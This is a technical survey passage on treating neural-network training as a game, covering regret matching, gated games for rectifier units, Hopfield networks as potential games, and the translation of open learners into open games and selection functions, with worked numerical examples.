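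In deep networks, each unit's protagonist ran its own copy of the algorithm. The parity task is to determine whether the number of ones among eight bits is odd. Folded parity first combines the bits in pairs, giving a one only where both bits are one, and then takes the parity of the results. Sparsity is the share of weights in each layer that were exactly zero.

| Task | Network | Repeats | Sparsity by layer |
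|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 8-32-1 | 100 | 18%, 13% (top to bottom) |
| Folded parity | 8-32-32-1 | 100 | 27%, 19%, 21% (top to bottom) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 784-1024-1024-10 | 10 | 32%, 26%, 63% (input to output) |
| MNIST, convolutional | three layers of 64 filters (5×5), then 10 outputs | 10 | 29%, 27%, 28%, 43% (input to output) |

Regret matching was competitive with standard methods on the parity tasks. On MNIST, it lowered the training loss about as fast as tuned RMSProp and faster than Adam or stochastic gradient descent, and the networks it trained made fewer errors on test images than those trained with the other methods. It ran 7% slower than RMSProp on the convolutional network and 85% slower on the fully connected one.

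Regret matching's advantage in test error and sparsity may have come from the limit on its weights rather than from the algorithm. The standard methods had no such limit, which Schuurmans and Zinkevich acknowledge might have made them generalise less well, and limiting the sum of absolute values is a well-known way to get sparse models. They did not report a comparison with Adam under the same limit. Their evidence on speed is stronger, because exponential weights and projected gradient descent had the same limit in the deep networks and were not competitive.

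Regret matching also needed more tuning in deep networks than one would expect of a method with no step size. At first it learned too quickly, and the top layers became sparse. The researchers fixed this by starting the running totals at random values with a large spread, using spreads from 50 to 500 and bounds from 10 to 30 across different layers and tasks.

These networks were small even for 2016, and Schuurmans and Zinkevich left larger and recurrent models to later work. Their deep game has no convergence guarantee because the problem is no longer convex. *Deep Learning Games* combines two settings, one in which players share a utility and one in which their choices are constrained. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) studies the convergence of regret matching in both.

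### Rectifier units that play only when active

*Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (Balduzzi, 2016) builds a game for the rectifier, the activation function that the other game leaves out. The players are again the units, and each chooses its incoming weights from a bounded, closed and convex set. This game has no zannis or antagonist, and each unit's loss is the loss of the whole network.

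He starts from networks whose units are all linear. The output is then a straight-line function of any one unit's weights, so a convex loss is convex for each unit separately, though not for all of them together. In the network with output pq and target 1, the first unit's loss is

½(pq − 1)² = ½q²(p − 1/q)²

whenever q is not zero. The first unit is therefore fitting p to the target 1/q, with an importance of q² that depends on the other unit. At q = 0 the importance is zero, and p makes no difference.

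Any nonlinear activation function breaks this convexity. However, a rectifier passes a positive sum on unchanged and outputs 0 otherwise. On a given example, units with negative sums contribute nothing to the output and receive no gradient from backpropagation, and the remaining units form a linear network. Balduzzi therefore lets a unit play, and incur a loss, only in rounds when it is active. He calls this a gated game. It also covers max-pooling, where a unit is active only if its output is the largest in its group.

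A unit's gated regret is its average regret over the rounds in which it was active. Suppose its allowed weights lie no more than D apart, its inputs have length at most G and the error signals from backpropagation are at most B. Under gradient descent with shrinking steps, its gated regret after T active rounds is then at most

(3/2)DGB/√T

With D = G = B = 1 this is almost the same as Zinkevich's bound on average regret. But G and B, and therefore the bound for each unit, depend on what the other units do.

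If every unit has low gated regret, the weights visited in training form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over all players' strategies in which no player could do better on average by committing to one fixed strategy. Balduzzi concludes from low regret that the network converges to a critical point, at a rate set by the gated regret. The regret bound alone does not establish this, because a bound on averages does not rule out weights that keep moving, and his proof gives no separate argument that they settle.

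Gated regret can also be low because a unit is inactive, even if the unit performs badly. Suppose a single rectifier unit has input 1, weight −1 and target 1, with loss ½(output − 1)². Its output is 0, so it receives no gradient and incurs a loss of 0.5 in every round, although a weight of 1 would give zero loss. Its ordinary regret grows without limit, but its gated regret is zero because it is never active. Balduzzi anticipates this objection and replies that players do not control when they are inactive, and that the problem is mild in practice. The second reply may be right, but the first is doubtful, since a unit's own weights help determine whether it is active.

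The two 2016 games suit different networks. Balduzzi's game requires each unit to be either linear or switched off, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh units, as well as leaky rectifiers, which keep a small slope below zero. Schuurmans and Zinkevich's game requires smooth activation functions. They also point out that Balduzzi does not characterise all the Nash equilibria of his game.

### Different choices of player

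The earlier essay *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (Balduzzi, 2015) treats each layer as a player and adds another player, Nature, which supplies the data. Each layer's loss is again the loss of the whole network. Balduzzi notes that the players could equally be single units or whole networks, and he anticipates the criticism that the framework is too general to be informative. The essay provides a language for describing learning systems and contains no new theorems.

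Gradient descent makes the same updates however we divide the weights among players, as long as every player uses the same step size, but the division does change the equilibria of the game on the true loss. For a network with output pq, the point p = q = 0 is a Nash equilibrium if the two weights belong to different players, but not if one player owns both, because that player could lower the loss by moving both to 1. Gradient descent that starts at p = q = 0 stays there in either case. A claim that a network has reached a Nash equilibrium therefore depends partly on a division into players that training does not use.

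Researchers can sometimes measure how close the players are to an equilibrium. *Potential Games for Self-Neighborhood Channel Mixing in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) treats the nodes of a graph as players, each with an action between 0 and 1. A single trained policy sets all the actions, so training does not guarantee an equilibrium. The researchers froze trained networks and calculated each node's regret, which is how much it could gain by changing only its own action, as a share of the range of its possible payoffs. Regret was lower when the policy had a higher learning rate.

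### Players that choose outputs or states

Balduzzi describes rectifier networks as gated potential games, with the network's loss as the potential. Djehiche and Tembine (2024), in *The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria of a non-potential game*, seem to contradict him. But in their main theorem the weights stay fixed, the players are layers, and a layer's action is its output. They consider a network that takes its own output as its next input, over and over, and they call the fixed points of this process its outcomes. Layer l picks the output z that minimises

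fₗ(z) + ½‖z − bₗ − Wₗxₗ₋₁‖²

where Wₗ and bₗ are its weights and bias, xₗ₋₁ is the previous layer's output, and fₗ is a penalty that depends on the activation function. For a rectifier, the penalty is 0 on outputs that are not negative and infinite on the rest. The best choice is then the nearest allowed number to the weighted sum, which is just what a rectifier computes. As with the moving cost of a gradient step, the objective is built so that the existing computation comes out as optimal.

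Djehiche and Tembine's theorem covers less than their title suggests. They show only that some networks with three or more layers give a game without a potential, and their example uses three layers that each project onto a different set. A language model generates text one token at a time and is not run to a fixed point of this kind. They also claim that their proof covers more activation functions than it does. The output that minimises the objective can never fall when the weighted sum rises, but their list of forty functions includes the bell-shaped Gaussian, which falls on one side of its peak. They have separate results in which layers choose weights, but those give every layer its own target output, whereas ordinary training data supply a target only for the last layer.

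Units that really do best-respond appear in a much older kind of network. In a Hopfield network, each unit i has a state xᵢ that is either +1 or −1, and each pair of units has a symmetric weight Jᵢⱼ. A unit updates by taking the sign of its local field,

hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxⱼ

where hᵢ is a bias and the sum runs over the other units. Neary (2026), in *Neural networks and games*, gives each unit a utility equal to its state times its local field. Taking the sign of the field is then exactly a best response. He proves that these networks are equivalent to games with two actions per player and a quadratic potential. The potential is the network's energy with its sign reversed, and the stable configurations are the Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises.

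The protagonists in the deep learning game also have linear utilities, but best responses to those utilities can make the loss much worse. A Hopfield unit can safely best-respond because its utility is exactly linear in its own state, however far the unit moves. It has only two states, which are the two ends of the line. The units must take turns, though. If two units with weight 1 between them and no biases start at +1 and −1 and update together, they swap states forever.

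The weights stay fixed while the units update. For a Hopfield network to store patterns and recover them from damaged copies, someone has to choose weights that make those patterns stable. Neary treats this as designing a game with the right equilibria. In his example, four units stand in a row, and the designer wants to store two patterns, all +1 and all −1. The chosen weights and biases make both stable, but they also make −1, −1, +1, +1 stable, and this unintended pattern has the highest potential. If the network starts from the all −1 pattern with the last unit flipped to +1, the result depends on the update order. The network recovers the stored pattern if the last unit updates before the third, but ends at the unintended one if the third updates first. With a random order, each outcome occurs half the time, even though every unit best-responds at every step.

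## Supervised learners translated into open games

Balduzzi's game and the one by Schuurmans and Zinkevich each cover only certain activation functions. *From open learners to open games* (Hedges, 2019) gives a single rule that turns a much wider class of learners into games, including learners that don't use gradients. The rule connects two definitions from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things join into larger things of the same kind. One definition describes a supervised learner and the other describes a piece of a game, and they have almost the same parts.

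### Open learners

Suppose we want to treat each layer of a two-layer network as a learner in its own right. The training data give a target for the network's final output but none for the first layer, so the first layer has nothing to learn from. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, solved this by giving every learner a way to pass a target back to whatever supplied its input. Their learner, which Hedges calls an open learner, has four parts:

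- a set P of possible parameters
- an implementation function I(p, a), which gives the output for parameters p and input a
- an update function U(p, a, b), which gives the new parameters after training on input a with target b
- a request function r(p, a, b), which gives the target that the learner passes back

Two learners can be joined by feeding the output of one into the other. The first learner, with parameters p, maps an input a to b = I(p, a). The second learner, with parameters q, updates on the input b and the final target c. Its request function takes q, b and c and returns a target b′ for the first learner, which then updates on a and b′. Both updates start from the old parameters.

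Gradient descent is one way to fill in these functions. With the loss E = ½(output − target)², they are

U = p − η∇ₚE and r = a − ∇ₐE

The update moves the parameters against the slope of the loss, and the request moves the input against it, but only the update uses the step size η. Other losses need a different formula for r, and Fong and colleagues require that, for a given output, the slope of the loss determines the target. Cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers, fails this requirement when an output is exactly 0 or 1, but in practice outputs stay strictly between these values.

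Their main theorem is that joining the layers and then applying gradient descent to the whole network gives the same learner as applying gradient descent to each layer and then joining the resulting learners. The proof uses the chain rule, which also makes backpropagation work.

The theorem needs a small correction. Fong and colleagues treat two parametrised functions as the same if some differentiable relabelling of the parameters turns one into the other, but such a relabelling can change the result of gradient descent. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − 3)² and η = 0.1. One step from θ = 0 gives θ = 0.3. If we store φ = 2θ instead and take a gradient step in φ, we get φ = 0.15, which is θ = 0.075. The result about joining layers still holds if we allow only relabellings that preserve distances.

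### Two layers with one weight each

Take two linear layers with weights p = 0.5 and q = 0.5, an input of 1, a target of 1 and a step size of 0.1. The first layer outputs 0.5, the second outputs 0.25, and the loss is about 0.281. The second layer's request is

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.25 − 1) = 0.875

The first layer now has a training example of its own, with input 1 and target 0.875. The two updates are

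p: 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 × (0.5 − 0.875) = 0.5375

q: 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 1) = 0.5375

Ordinary backpropagation gives the same result. The derivative of ½(pq − 1)² is q(pq − 1) with respect to p and p(pq − 1) with respect to q, and both equal −0.375 here. The loss falls to about 0.253. The first layer also produces a request, 1.1875, which would be the target for an earlier layer if there were one.

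Fong and colleagues interpret the request as a corrected input that would have reduced the error. This is true in the example, where an input of 0.875 would have raised the second layer's output from 0.25 to 0.4375. But for a linear layer with weight q, replacing the input with the request multiplies the error by 1 − q², which increases its size whenever q² is above 2. If q = 3 and both the input and the target are 1, the output is 3 and the request is −5, which would give an output of −15, much further from the target.

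The first layer's update would still be correct, because the gap between its output and the request equals the slope of the final loss. The request encodes that slope as a target, which need not be a good value for the first layer to reach. In the example with p = q = 0.5, the first layer would meet the request at p = 0.875, but if q stays at 0.5, the final loss is lowest at p = 2.

### Open games

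Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, wanted to build large games from small ones. An ordinary game is complete, with every payoff specified, so it has no loose ends where another game could attach. An open game does. It receives an observation x from whatever came before, produces a move y, gets something back from whatever comes after, and passes something back in turn. It also has four parts:

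- a set Σ of strategy profiles, each of which fixes a strategy for every player in the game
- a play function, which gives the move for a strategy profile σ and an observation x
- a coplay function, which gives what the game passes back
- a best response relation B(x, k), which is a set of pairs (σ, σ′) in which σ′ counts as a best response to σ

They illustrate coplay with someone who gives money to a friend who knows champagne. The friend buys a bottle and hands it over, and his coplay function determines what the giver gets back.

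In the best response relation, k is a function that assigns a return to every possible move, including moves nobody makes. Together, x and k form a context, which stands in for the rest of the world so that we can identify best responses before connecting the game to anything else. A strategy profile that is a best response to itself in a given context is a Nash equilibrium in that context.

Ghani and colleagues place no conditions on any of the four parts, and they state that the definition does not require a player to maximise a utility. They introduce maximisation through a particular kind of open game, which they call a decision. In a decision, a single agent observes x, chooses y and receives the real number k(y). Its best responses are the strategies that choose a y with the highest k(y).

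The general definition of an open game is loose because two maximisers joined together do not always behave like one maximiser. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each maximise their own payoff both defect, although a single agent who controlled both moves would cooperate. If every open game had to maximise something, joining two of them could produce something that was not an open game.

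### The translation, part by part

Hedges pairs up the four parts. The last column gives the values for the example's second layer, which receives an input of 0.5 and a target of 1.

| Open learner | Open game | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Strategy profiles | q = 0.5 |
| Implementation | Play | output 0.25 |
| Request | Coplay | 0.875 passed back |
| Update | Best response | q = 0.5375 |

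In the first three rows, he copies the learner's part without any change. The last row needs a formula, because an update function takes one target while a best response relation takes a whole function k:

B(h, k) = {(p, U(p, h, k(I(p, h)))) : p ∈ P}

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. With parameters p and input h, the learner outputs I(p, h). The context returns k(I(p, h)), which the learner uses as its target. The update function then gives new parameters, and the formula makes them the only best response to p. In ordinary supervised learning, the target does not depend on the learner's output, so k is constant. In the example, k(y) = 1 for every y.

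Hedges proves that the translation preserves composition, which means that joining two learners and translating the result gives the same game as translating each learner and joining the games. In the two-layer example, the second layer's context is the input 0.5 with the constant function 1. The rule for joining open games works out the first layer's context from the second layer's play and coplay, with q held at 0.5. It consists of the input 1 and the function

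k′(y) = y − 0.5(0.5y − 1) = 0.75y + 0.5

The first layer outputs 0.5, and k′(0.5) = 0.875, the same request as before. The joined game therefore pairs the weights (0.5, 0.5) with (0.5375, 0.5375). The translation also preserves the operation of placing two learners side by side.

He also proves that the translation is faithful in the category-theoretic sense: different learners with the same kinds of input and output never become the same game. One can recover a learner's update from its game by choosing a context whose k is constant at the target of interest and reading off the best response. Faithfulness does not establish whether the game accurately describes what the learner is trying to do. It also depends on a strict standard of sameness, under which two learners are equal only if their parameters match one to one. *Learners are Almost Free Compact Closed* (2025) calls learners under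 this standard intensional, because two of them can count as different even when they behave identically on all data.

The translation is not full, so some open games of the right type do not come from any learner. A translated learner has exactly one best response to each strategy, while a utility maximiser may have several equally good ones. Hedges gives the deeper reason that a learner uses the value of k only at the output it produced, while a player can use all of k, including the returns to moves it did not make. He suggests that this is the only significant difference between elementary machine learning and elementary game theory.

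### Best responses without a utility

Another difference is that players in elementary game theory have utilities, while Hedges's formula contains none and allows any update function. Suppose the two layers in the example keep the same requests but step up the slope of the loss instead of down it. Both weights then move to 0.4625, and the loss rises from about 0.281 to about 0.309. Under the translation, 0.4625 is now the best response to 0.5. A learner that never changes its parameters can also be translated, and every parameter setting is then a Nash equilibrium. Hedges does not discuss these cases, but they follow from his definition.

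Fong and colleagues acknowledge the same freedom for learners. They hope that an update brings the output closer to the target, but add that "this is not a requirement". The loss function is used only in the step that turns a parametrised function into a learner, and the resulting learner has no separate record of it.

A translated learner's behaviour is hard to reconcile with maximising any fixed utility, even when the learner uses ordinary gradient descent. One could still argue that a best response relation does not need to come from a utility function. *Bayesian open games* (2019) describes the best response function as an abstraction from the utility functions of classical game theory, and economists study agents who follow rules other than utility maximisation.

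The simplest case is a learner with no input and a single parameter θ, which is also its output. With a target of 3 and a step size of 0.1, its best response to θ = 0 is 0.3 and its best response to θ = 1 is 1.2. A lone utility maximiser, however, has the same best responses wherever it starts. Ghani and colleagues make this point about decisions, where the agent's previous strategy plays no role because there is no other player to respond to. No fixed utility can therefore make both 0.3 and 1.2 the unique best response in the same context, and the moving-cost identity does not provide a fixed utility. A step size of 1 is an exception, since the learner then moves straight to 3 from anywhere.

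We can also put a utility-maximising decision in the learner's place, because the two have the same type. The context returns 3 whatever the move. The learner treats this number as a target and moves towards it, whereas the decision treats it as a payoff, so every move is a best response. The learner receives information about where its output should be, and it would be a mistake to call this information a utility just because it takes the utility's place in the definition.

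Ghani and colleagues also allow players with goals other than maximising utility. One such player accepts a move y exactly when the outcome k(y) equals y. This fits the one-parameter learner better, because that learner is at rest exactly when its output equals the target. But a learner that climbs the loss is at rest at the same point, so the equilibria do not distinguish a learner that reduces its error from one that increases it. For example, at θ = 2.9 with a target of 3, gradient descent moves to 2.91 and gradient ascent to 2.89.

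A gradient-based learner makes better responses for the utility −L if its step size is small enough, but this follows from the earlier bound on curvature and doesn't require open games.

The translation also does not specify who the players are. Hedges describes each parameter as acting as though one player controlled it, but the formal definition contains only the set P, with no division into players. Ghani and colleagues found that games with different numbers of players can be equivalent under their definition. For example, the prisoner's dilemma has four strategy profiles, and mutual defection is the best response to all of them. A single agent choosing among four options, with one clearly best, gives the same open game. They regard this as a technical side effect that disappears in a richer version of the theory. One player per parameter is still a natural reading, since Fong and colleagues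 build every neuron from learners that have at most one parameter each. But the game is the same if we treat a whole layer, or the whole network, as one player.

For the network with output pq, p = q = 0 is always an equilibrium of the translated game, because the gradient is zero there and the update leaves both weights unchanged. In the game on the true loss, whether this point was an equilibrium depended on the choice of players.

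### Equilibrium for one example at a time

The context of a translated learner contains a single training example, so whether the learner is at equilibrium depends on that example. Suppose a learner outputs θ times its input, and the data consist of two examples with the same input, (1, 1) and (1, 3). The average loss is lowest at θ = 2, but this is not an equilibrium for either example. With a step size of 0.1, (1, 1) moves θ from 2 to 1.9, and (1, 3) moves it from 2 to 2.1. The only equilibrium is θ = 1 for (1, 1) and θ = 3 for (1, 3). If the examples alternate, θ eventually switches between about 1.95 and 2.05.

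We can avoid this by treating the whole data set as one example. A learner that takes both inputs at once, applies the same θ to each and adds up the errors has the update

θ − 0.1[(θ − 1) + (θ − 3)]

which is at rest only at θ = 2. This is still an open learner, and its translation has the right equilibrium. But the data set is now part of the context, and training with small random batches changes the context at every step. The problem also disappears when some parameter setting fits every example exactly, because that setting is then a resting point for each of them. Large networks can often fit their training data this closely, but noisy labels like those in the example make an exact fit impossible.

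Even with the whole data set in the context, the equilibria of a translated gradient learner are the critical points of the loss, as in the deep learning game. Schuurmans and Zinkevich had to prove this because equilibria in their game are defined by the players' utilities. In Hedges's game, it follows almost immediately from the definition.

### Hedges's caveats and the Cournot program

Hedges limits his claim to "sufficiently simple" networks, without feedback connections or other complications. Optimisers with memory, such as Adam, fit the definition only if P also contains their running averages. A strategy then includes numbers that have no effect on the network's current output. He also warns that repeatedly applying the best response relation makes little sense in games generally, because it typically does not lead to an equilibrium. It does make sense in games that come from learning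 algorithms, where repeated best response is training.

Hedges tried the connection in the other direction with a small program. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. He already had a version of this game, written as an open game in the programming language Haskell, in which each firm picked the quantity with the highest profit. He replaced that search with a single gradient step, calculated by a crude numerical method. When he ran the new rule repeatedly, the firms' quantities quickly converged to the market equilibrium.

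Suppose, for example, that production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output. With two firms, each firm's profit has slope 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ in its own quantity q₁, where q₂ is the other firm's quantity, and at equilibrium both produce 4. If both start at 0 and take gradient steps of size 0.1, they produce 1.2, then 2.04, and about 3.89 after ten steps. If they instead play exact best responses, they converge faster, producing 6, 3, 4.5 and then 3.75. With three firms, the equilibrium quantity is 3. Firms that start at 0 and play exact best responses simultaneously alternate between 6 and 0 forever, while firms that take gradient steps of size 0.1 converge to 3.

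The firms in this program have a real utility, profit, and each step moves them up its slope. They therefore resemble utility-maximising learners more closely than anything the translation produces. But Hedges says the program was inspired by the translation and is not formally an instance of it. A likely obstacle is that estimating the slope numerically requires the profit at two or more nearby quantities, while a translated learner gets only one return. The evidence is also slight, since he describes only one program and gives no figures.

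Hedges ends his note with ten open questions, one of which is whether the program can become a formal example. Another is whether one can build a utility-maximising player from a learner by adding fixed functions that convert its inputs, outputs and returns. This question matters most for reading learners as utility maximisers because, as Hedges points out, the decision is exactly where maximising a real number enters compositional game theory. He also asks whether learning players could give game theory a more realistic foundation, whether neural networks could approximate equilibria that are too hard to compute exactly, and whether open games could describe generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. He adds that the connection needs attention from someone who knows applied machine learning.

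Later work has answered only some of this. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) puts learners and games into one framework and uses it to describe generative adversarial networks. It points out that earlier open games left the agents' rewards implicit, and it treats agency as a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021) lists a link between gradient-based learning and game theory as a key topic for future work, as does *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024). *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) extends open games to approximately optimal strategies, which are closer to what a gradient step achieves, but presents the application to backpropagation only as a possibility.

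## What a player sees and what a gradient tells a learner

Hedges's learners use only the payoff from the move they made, while players can use the payoffs from every possible move. A gradient provides an intermediate amount of information, because it tells a learner something about nearby moves. In *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, Capucci (2023) rebuilt open games with this in mind, so that a whole payoff function travels backwards through the game, much as gradients travel backwards through a network in backpropagation.

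In the study of narrative, "diegetic" describes whatever exists inside the story, which includes dialogue but not a voice-over. Earlier open games described the moves and payoffs, but a test outside the game determined which strategies were in equilibrium. Capucci wanted the players' reasoning about alternatives to be part of the game. In a talk also called *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games*, Capucci (2022) points out that learners already have this feature. Running a network produces a loss, but training it also requires knowing how the loss would change if the parameters were different, which backpropagation computes.

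### Selection functions

A selection function describes a player's preferences. It takes a payoff function, the full table of what the player would get from each strategy, and returns the set of strategies the player would accept. The standard example is argmax, which returns the strategies with the highest payoff. Ghani also uses ε-argmax, which accepts any strategy whose payoff is within ε of the highest.

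*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021) attaches a selection function to the strategies of an open game. To combine two players, it uses an operation called the Nash product, written ⊗ below. A pair of strategies passes the combined test if each player accepts its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. Two players who both use argmax therefore accept exactly the Nash equilibria, which Ghani writes as

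Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax

In Capucci's version, a selection function also takes the player's current strategy as input. A gradient step fits this definition too, because it takes the current parameter θ and a differentiable payoff function u and returns the single strategy θ + ηu′(θ).

In *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)*, Plotkin and Xie (2025) designed a programming language in which gradient descent and argmax are interchangeable. A program can leave a choice open for a separate piece of code, called a handler, to make. Every handler receives a function that gives the later loss for each possible choice. One of their handlers compares the options and picks the best. Another uses only the function's gradient at the current parameters to take a step of size 0.01.

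### Payoff functions sent backwards

Suppose a stage of a game starts in state x̄, and its player uses strategy ω̄. The play function turns these into an outcome, play(ω̄, x̄). Later stages send back a payoff function u, which gives a payoff for every outcome and not only for the one that occurred. From this, Capucci computes two new payoff functions:

u₁(ω) = u(play(ω, x̄)) and u₂(x) = u(play(ω̄, x))

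The player receives u₁, which gives the payoff from each strategy it could have used in the same state. The previous stage receives u₂, which gives the payoff from each state it could have produced if this player's strategy stayed the same. In earlier open games, the designer had to specify coplay, the function that passes information back, separately from play. Here, play determines coplay, just as a differentiable function determines its reverse derivative, the rule that turns a slope at its output into slopes at its inputs.

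The earlier network, with weights p = q = 0.5 and a target of 1, illustrates the comparison. Its first layer outputs h = p, its final output is z = qh, and the payoff is −½(z − 1)².

| | Player | Gradient-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback about the output z | −½(z − 1)² for every z | slope 0.75 at z = 0.25 |
| Feedback to the first layer about h | −½(0.5h − 1)² for every h | slope 0.375 at h = 0.5 |
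| Feedback about q | −½(0.5q − 1)² for every q | slope 0.375 at q = 0.5 |
| Feedback about p | −½(0.5p − 1)² for every p | slope 0.375 at p = 0.5 |
| Rule for moving | argmax | gradient step of size 0.1 |
| New value of each weight | 2 | 0.5375 |

The slope is reliable only for small changes. Using the slope at an output of 0.25 to estimate the effect of raising the output to 4 gives a payoff increase of about 2.81, but the payoff function shows that the payoff would fall by about 4.22.

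Capucci also considers sending back u(z) − u(z̄), the gain from replacing the actual outcome z̄ with z. He calls this a sort of discrete differential and finds it a more convincing counterpart to the slope than u itself. He also calls it regret, meaning regret over a single play of the game rather than a total over many rounds. Since u(z̄) is a constant, subtracting it does not change which strategies argmax selects.

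### From a slope to a step

A slope is not yet a move. It is a linear function that predicts the gain from each small change in the parameters, and the learner needs a rule for turning it into a direction. Capucci writes this rule as an argmax as well. If s is the list of slopes, the learner picks the change v that maximises

⟨s, v⟩ / ‖v‖

which is the predicted gain per unit of distance. In the example, s = (0.375, 0.375), so the best direction raises both weights equally.

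This formula gives only the direction of the step, because doubling v leaves the ratio unchanged. In gradient descent, the length depends on the size of the slope and the step size η. Capucci treats the method as a series of short straight moves that approximate a continuous flow. His comparison between argmax and a gradient step relies on a chosen measure of distance, as the moving-cost identity does.

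He acknowledges another mismatch. A learner's slope assigns values to changes, and its rule produces a change, whereas a payoff function assigns values to single strategies but a selection function produces a set of them. He suggests valuing a set by adding up the values of its members, but says a proper explanation needs more theory. If the set is infinite, which is possible when the strategies are real-valued weights, the sum can be infinite or undefined.

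### Resting points and Nash equilibria

Capucci's main theorem concerns any finite number of players who each use argmax. For a strategy profile ω, let G(ω) be the set of profiles in which every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies in ω. The theorem states that

ω is a Nash equilibrium if and only if ω is in G(ω)

The proof traces the payoff function back to each player and shows that G(ω) contains exactly the best responses to ω, so the result follows from the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The theorem is therefore mainly a check that the new construction gives the standard answer without a separate equilibrium test. It does not show that players who keep responding to one another will reach an equilibrium.

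The theorem also depends on argmax. If the players use gradient steps as their selection functions, the fixed points are the critical points, which need not be Nash equilibria. Even with argmax, players at a Nash equilibrium ω need not stay there, because G(ω) may contain other profiles. At p = q = 0, for example, it contains every pair of weights, so both players could move to 1 and reach the highest payoff, while gradient descent would stay at 0.

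Open games are attractive mainly because one can work out the equilibria of a large game from those of its parts. Capucci expects this to hold for his version too, but leaves the proof to later work.

### How a coalition becomes separate players

The formulas for u₁ and u₂ contain a step that is easy to miss. The payoff u(play(ω, x)) depends on ω and x together, but neither recipient gets the joint function. Each gets a version in which the other's choice is fixed at its actual value. Capucci calls this step the Nashator. For two choices x and y with actual values x̄ and ȳ, it replaces the joint payoff function u(x, y) with the pair

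u(x, ȳ) and u(x̄, y)

In the network, the joint payoff is −½(pq − 1)². Applying the construction to the whole network gives one player who controls both weights and receives this joint function. This player can choose any pair with pq = 1, such as p = q = 1. Applying the construction to each layer and then connecting the layers gives two players, each of whom receives only the payoff from changing their own weight. Applying the Nashator to the single player's feedback turns the first game into the second. The weights and payoffs are the same in both games, but the two players can't compare joint changes, so p = q = 0 is an equilibrium for them but not for the single player.

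The two separate functions do not determine the joint one. Suppose we add 2(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5) to the joint payoff. The extra term is zero whenever either weight is 0.5, so both players receive the same functions as before, and the best response for each is still 2. But if both weights move to 2, the payoff is −4.5 in the original game and 0 in the modified one. Players who start at p = q = 0.5 and see only their own alternatives cannot tell which game they are in.

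Capucci notes that modellers have a standard way to break up a coalition but not to form one, because its members must agree how to share the payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, Capucci and colleagues merge the two players into one who maximises the sum of their payoffs. The modeller chooses to use the sum, and combining the payoffs differently could change the result. In the network, the two players already share a payoff, so they have nothing to divide. A coalition would still need the joint function, because the separate ones cannot replace it.

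### Why gradients survive the split

Capucci argues that gradients behave differently, and he regards this as the crucial difference between learners and games. The gradient of the joint payoff at p = q = 0.5 predicts that small changes Δp and Δq will increase the payoff by

0.375Δp + 0.375Δq

We can give the first term to one weight and the second to the other, then add them to recover the joint prediction, so splitting a gradient loses no information. In category theory, the construction that sends slopes backwards is called strong monoidal, meaning that joint feedback about two things is equivalent to a pair of separate feedbacks, one about each. The construction that sends payoff functions backwards is only lax monoidal: we can get the pair from the joint feedback, but we can't always recover the joint feedback from the pair. Capucci traces many of the distinctive features of non-cooperative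 games to this.

A gradient gives a learner no more information about joint changes than a player has. The exact change in payoff contains a term in ΔpΔq, which measures how the effect of changing one weight depends on the other. The gradient omits this term even before it is split. In the modified game, the extra term has zero slope at p = q = 0.5, so even a learner that controls both weights cannot distinguish the two games there from the gradient alone. Splitting the gradient is therefore harmless, because the information that the split would have removed is already missing.

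Gradient descent makes the same updates whether we treat a network as one player or many, because the slope of a player's payoff function, with the other weights fixed, is that player's component of the joint gradient.

Tied weights, where a network uses one weight in two places, show the practical value of this. If both layers of the example use the same weight w, the payoff is −½(w² − 1)², and its slope at w = 0.5 is 0.75. A program can treat the two uses as separate weights, find a slope of 0.375 for each, and add them to get 0.75. Capucci and colleagues describe weight tying as copying a parameter on the forward pass and summing its gradients on the backward pass. Best responses can't be added this way. At w = 0.5, each copy's best response to the other is 2, while a player who knew that the copies move together would choose 1 or −1. In Capucci's games, a player who moves at two different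 stages must therefore receive its payoff function from the whole game at once, because otherwise the construction would turn it into two players.

### Two best responses at once

In the network with separate weights, each weight's best response is the reciprocal of the other, provided the other is nonzero. Starting from p = q = 0.5, either weight alone could raise the payoff from −0.281 to its maximum of 0 by moving to 2. If both move to 2 together, the output becomes 4 and the payoff falls to −4.5. The best response to 2 is 0.5, so both then move back, and they alternate between 0.5 and 2 forever. If the weights moved one at a time, p would move to 2 and q would already be at its best response, so neither would move again.

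A gradient step with step size 0.1 moves both weights to 0.5375 and raises the payoff slightly, to −0.253. The payoff improves even though neither learner allows for the other's move, because the short step keeps the interaction between the weights small. Jumping to 2 gave a payoff 4.5 higher in the modified game than in the original, but the same gradient step gives a payoff only 0.003 higher.

Gradient steps lose this advantage if they are too long. With a step size of 4, both weights move by 4 × 0.375 = 1.5 and land on 2, where the two best responses also put them. In this example, the payoff rises for any positive step size below about 2.19 and falls for any larger one.

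A short gradient step is also a poor approximation to a best response. Ghani measures closeness by payoff rather than by distance between strategies. If q stays at 0.5 and p moves to 0.5375, the gap between the payoff and its maximum shrinks only from 0.281 to about 0.267. An ε-argmax player would accept this step only if its tolerance ε were at least 0.267. For these two weights, small individual gains work better than the largest ones available.

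### Attempts at a common framework

Hedges's translation led several researchers to look for a single structure that contains both learners and games. In a 2019 work in progress, Dalrymple proposed one called dioptics, which built on optics, processes with a forward pass and a backward pass. Dalrymple aimed to show, but had not yet fully proved, that learners and open games both fit into this structure without losing any distinctions. Dalrymple also aimed to extend gradient-based learning beyond ordinary Euclidean parameter spaces.

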